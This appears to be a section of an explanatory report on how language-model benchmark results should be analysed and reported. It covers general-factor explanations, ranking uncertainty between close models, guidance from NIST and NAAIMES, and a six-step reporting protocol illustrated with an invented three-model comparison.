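Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

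Both explanations can produce the same correlations. Suppose a model's maths and coding scores each equal B plus their own independent variation. B could be a general ability that helps with both subjects. It could also be the developer's budget, spent half on maths training and half on coding training that has no effect on maths. Factor analysis finds the same general factor either way. More models or better statistics would not distinguish the explanations, because they differ in what would happen if a developer trained only one of the abilities.

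Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence since Charles Spearman described a general factor in 1904. Krakauer describes two alternatives to a single mental ability, both of which also predict a general factor. Tests might correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes, as Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, or because abilities help each other develop.

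A developer could distinguish between the explanations by giving a model extra training in coding alone and checking whether it also got better at medicine or maths. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether its scores correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

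Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this explanation, though such training might generalise to other tasks. Both explanations could be partly right, with some skills carrying over and others needing separate work.

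For a popular task, which explanation is correct matters little to a buyer, because developers have trained for the task and the index will predict performance reasonably well. But for a task that developers have ignored, the model with the highest index score is still a good choice if there is a single underlying ability. If the abilities are separate, its score may not predict much about its performance on that task.

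### Why close rivals can come out in the wrong order

A general factor can account for most of the differences among all models and still be a poor guide to two similar ones. In Zhu's data, the first component accounts for an average of 79.4% of the variance on a benchmark, which leaves 20.6% for everything else. Suppose two models are d standard deviations apart on the general factor. If the rest of the variation is normally distributed and independent between models, the chance that the stronger one also leads on a typical benchmark is

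Φ(d × √(0.794/(2 × 0.206))) = Φ(1.39d),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The 2 is there because both models have their own strengths and weaknesses.

| Gap on the general factor (standard deviations) | Chance that the stronger model leads |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 56% |

Models from different generations often differ by a standard deviation or more on the general factor, so it usually orders them correctly on any given benchmark. When two models differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, it does little better than chance. These figures assume the general factor is known exactly, so an estimate would do slightly worse.

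Leading models usually have similar scores. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so that gap equaled only four or five months of progress. The first and tenth models were very roughly half a standard deviation apart, judging by the spread of the 17 notable models they list scores for. If so, the tenth would beat the first on about one benchmark in four.

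The gaps between models also depend on how researchers build the scale. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares two capability scales for the same 14 models. The scales rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but the four strongest models span 0.42 on one scale and only 0.13 on the other. The choice of scale can therefore affect whether the leader looks clearly ahead. Switching scales also changed 30% of the paper's verdicts about individual measures.

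Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, which removes most of the effect of release date and is closer to the choice a buyer faces. A buyer interested in one field can also use a narrower index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability using only its results in maths or software engineering. A model with 160 for maths and 155 overall does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The narrower estimate reduces the error from ignoring a model's specialities, but it uses fewer benchmarks, sometimes only two, which increases the error from chance.

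## What should a report of evaluation results state?

A report should let readers work out what the testers measured, which configurations they compared, how much of each difference could be due to chance, and how much the ranking depends on the way they combined the benchmarks. Most papers that introduce a benchmark don't address the role of chance.

### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. GPT-4o mini narrowed 2,189 candidates to 522, from which 29 experts selected the 445. Only 16.0% of these papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

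These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even if the true share were double the reported 16%, about two thirds of the papers would still compare models without allowing for luck. The review covers researchers who introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't show what developers report when they release a model.

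The reviewers also found that 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching. They recommend that researchers measure how format requirements affect scores and check any software that extracts answers. Such checks would catch failures like Phi-4's under the JSON template.

### What official bodies ask for

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge". One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST asks testers to quantify uncertainty, to consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment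 on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the part on analysis and reporting in detail.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and require several runs of each task. They ran 14 models five times per task and point out that accuracy alone does not show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones. If it always fails the same tasks, its owner can give those to a person. Adding questions usually makes an average more precise than repeating runs does, but a company that plans to let an agent work unsupervised needs repeated runs to check that the agent is consistent.

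NAAIMES, the international network of government bodies, completed its own guidance in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as the network's first such document. NAAIMES asks testers to report standard errors or intervals, keep full logs, record the version of the test code and the configuration, and state whether the model's safeguards were on. It says testers should score all models by the same rules, but may use different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out what each one can do.

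NAAIMES suggests that testers who tune their prompts use 70% to 80% of the benchmark for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150 for the score. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error would then be 3.7 to 4.6 percentage points, instead of 2.0 with all 500 questions. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. A tester who wants to compare models with similar accuracy on a small benchmark may do better not to tune the prompts.

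The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other documents. It therefore helps testers produce scores that others can check, but gives little help with turning those scores into a ranking.

### A short protocol

Each of these six steps deals with a source of error from the earlier sections.

1. **Name the claim and the target quantity before the test.** Otherwise a tester can look through the results for a benchmark on which the preferred model happens to win.
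2. **Fix or sample the prompts and scaffolds, and say which.** The order of the models may change under other prompts or scaffolds. One fixed prompt supports a claim about that prompt, while a varied sample can support a claim about the average.
3. **Publish the result for every question.** Totals alone do not let outsiders pair two models' answers, allow for related questions or look for marking errors.
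4. **Report paired differences and rank intervals.** A list of scores in order makes luck look like a ranking.
5. **Show the scores on each benchmark beside any composite score.** A model can have a mediocre average and still be the best at the reader's task.
6. **State the weights, and say how the top places change under others.** Some leads exist only under one set of weights.

The target quantity chosen in step 1 can affect whether a difference between two models is significant. NIST analysed 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that two models may differ significantly on the exact questions in a test but not on the wider population of similar questions.

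The plan should also specify the method of analysis. Zhu tested whether several factors predict benchmark scores better than one, fixing four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance and reporting the two that failed. But Zhu did not specify in the plan which prediction method would be used to decide the last hypothesis. Linear methods and decision trees led to opposite conclusions, and Zhu reported both.

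For step 2, the report has to describe the whole configuration, including reasoning effort, the number of runs and how much tuning each model received. It should also identify who ran each model. If a table puts a developer's own results beside figures copied from a rival's announcement, the results may come from different test setups, as happened with LLaMA on MMLU in 2023.

Publishing results by question (step 3) can show differences that overall scores hide. The models in NIST's analysis averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, a model usually got the same result each time it tried a given question, but results varied a lot from question to question. On the argument problems, repeated attempts at the same question varied more. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision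 of a score more on the argument problems than on the table problems.

Developers can train models on published questions, which is a good reason to keep some of this material private. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private as a protection. A tester can still publish a file of marks that identifies each question only by a number and a label for its group. Outsiders could use this file to make paired comparisons and calculate clustered standard errors, but not to check the marking. The tester could give an independent reviewer access to the transcripts for that purpose.

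A chart of how the ranking changes with the weights can help with the last two steps. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* uses one, with standard errors, for a collection of image tasks. The analysis shows that a model with a poor overall result can still dominate certain types of task.

### The protocol applied to one comparison

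Suppose a company needs a model mainly to answer questions about contracts, and sometimes to help with coding and science. Before testing, it names accuracy on document questions as its main target and the equally weighted average of three benchmarks as its second. Each benchmark has 400 questions. The company uses four prompt templates for documents and science, and runs the coding tasks in the scaffold its programmers already use. It gives every model the same reasoning effort and does no tuning.

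The paired standard error of the difference between two models is 1.8 points on each benchmark. All the figures here are invented.

| Benchmark | A | B | C | A's lead over B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 74% | 70% | 60% | 4 | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| Coding | 70% | 72% | 58% | −2 | −5.5 to 1.5 |
| Science | 66% | 65% | 56% | 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 |
| Average | 70% | 69% | 58% | 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 |

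The interval for A's average lead over B includes zero, so the rank interval is 1 to 2 for both. An ordinary leaderboard would show the averages and put A first. C is clearly third. It trails A and B by at least nine points on every benchmark, so no choice of weights could move it up.

A report should give the date of the evaluation plan, because the threshold for significance depends on whether the benchmark was chosen before the results were seen. A's lead on documents has a p-value of 0.026, which is significant at the 5% level because the company had chosen documents in advance, so only one test counts. If it had instead looked at all three benchmarks and picked the one with the biggest gap, the p-value would have needed to be below 0.05/3 = 0.017, and the lead would not have been significant.

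A's lead on documents also ranged from 1 to 7 points across the four templates. A tester who used only the least favourable template would have seen almost a tie. The interval in the table was calculated for these four templates only, so it does not cover how the lead might change with a fifth.

To see how the weights matter, let w be the weight of coding, with documents and science sharing the rest equally. A's lead on the average is then

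2.5 × (1 − w) − 2w,

which is one point at equal weights and zero when w is about 56%. With more weight than that on coding, B comes first.

"Model A is best" is therefore too strong. The data allow this statement:

> On document questions, which we chose in advance as the main use, A scored 4 points higher than B on average over four prompts (95% interval 0.5 to 7.5). When the three benchmarks are weighted equally, A and B are too close to rank, and both score higher than C. B would have the higher average if coding made up more than 56% of the weight.

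Even if the company cared only about the average, it should still buy A at equal prices, because a Bayesian comparison gives A about an 83% chance of having the higher average. If B were much cheaper, an expected gain of one point might not justify A's higher price.

### What the extra reporting costs

Most of the protocol needs no additional runs. The testers already have the scores for every question, and a short program can calculate the paired differences, the rank intervals and the effect of other weights. Writing down the claim in advance takes about an hour.

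Varying the prompts and scaffolds takes the most work. In the example, testing three models with four templates on 800 document and science questions takes 9,600 answers, compared with 2,400 for one template. The company could instead divide the questions at random among the four templates, giving all three models each question in the same form. That takes 2,400 answers and still estimates the average over the four templates, though with somewhat more noise. With only 100 questions per template on each benchmark, the company would learn little about any single template.

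Saving effort on scaffolds is harder, because agent runs are long and someone has to set up each scaffold. A company that will use only one scaffold can test models with that one and limit its claim to it. A public leaderboard presented as a general ranking of models needs several scaffolds, but pooling tasks from different benchmarks makes its ranking more reliable for the same number of runs.

NAAIMES does not say which practices a tester with little money should put first, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. The tester could sensibly begin with the steps that cost nothing, then divide the questions among several prompts, and pay for more scaffolds or repeated runs only if the claim depends on them. NAAIMES does advise a small trial run before the full one, which can save the cost of repeating the whole test because of a bug.

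### The demand for a single number

Many readers need a single number, because a buyer has to pick one model and an official who follows hundreds of them can't study a table for each. A composite score is a reasonable way to make a shortlist, and the protocol allows testers to publish one. Stating which models are too close to rank adds only a few words, as in "A 70, B 69, C 58, with A and B too close to rank," and a buyer then knows not to pay much extra for A's one-point lead.

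In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) tested models under a range of ordinary system prompts (standing instructions that set how a model should behave), such as telling it to be concise or to check its work. They report each model's mean score on three benchmarks and its standard deviation across prompts, which ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points. They also summarise the standard deviation as a letter grade, from AAA for the steadiest quarter of the models to BBB for the least steady.

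The two numbers are useful, but the grade can mislead. A quarter of the models will get BBB no matter how steady they all are, and a model's grade can change when other models join the comparison. Song and colleagues also suggest setting an acceptable level of steadiness first, then choosing the model with the highest mean among those that meet it. Applied strictly, this rule could reject a model that averages 80% with a standard deviation of 2.6 in favour of one that averages 70% with a standard deviation of 0.6, although the first would score higher under nearly any prompt.

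Another solution is to report the total along with the results that make it up. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST pilot programme, ARIA, that arranges results in a tree with several levels so that evaluators can trace the combined result to more detailed ones. A buyer who only wants a shortlist can use the combined result, while one with particular needs can check the lower levels or build a test around its own work. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for building such a test.

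Some policy questions require a measure of what models can do rather than a rank. An official who wants to know whether any model can help with a dangerous task needs to know how well the models do when testers try hard to bring out their abilities. Even the tenth-ranked model's result could be worrying. NAAIMES advises testers to match the statistic to the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.
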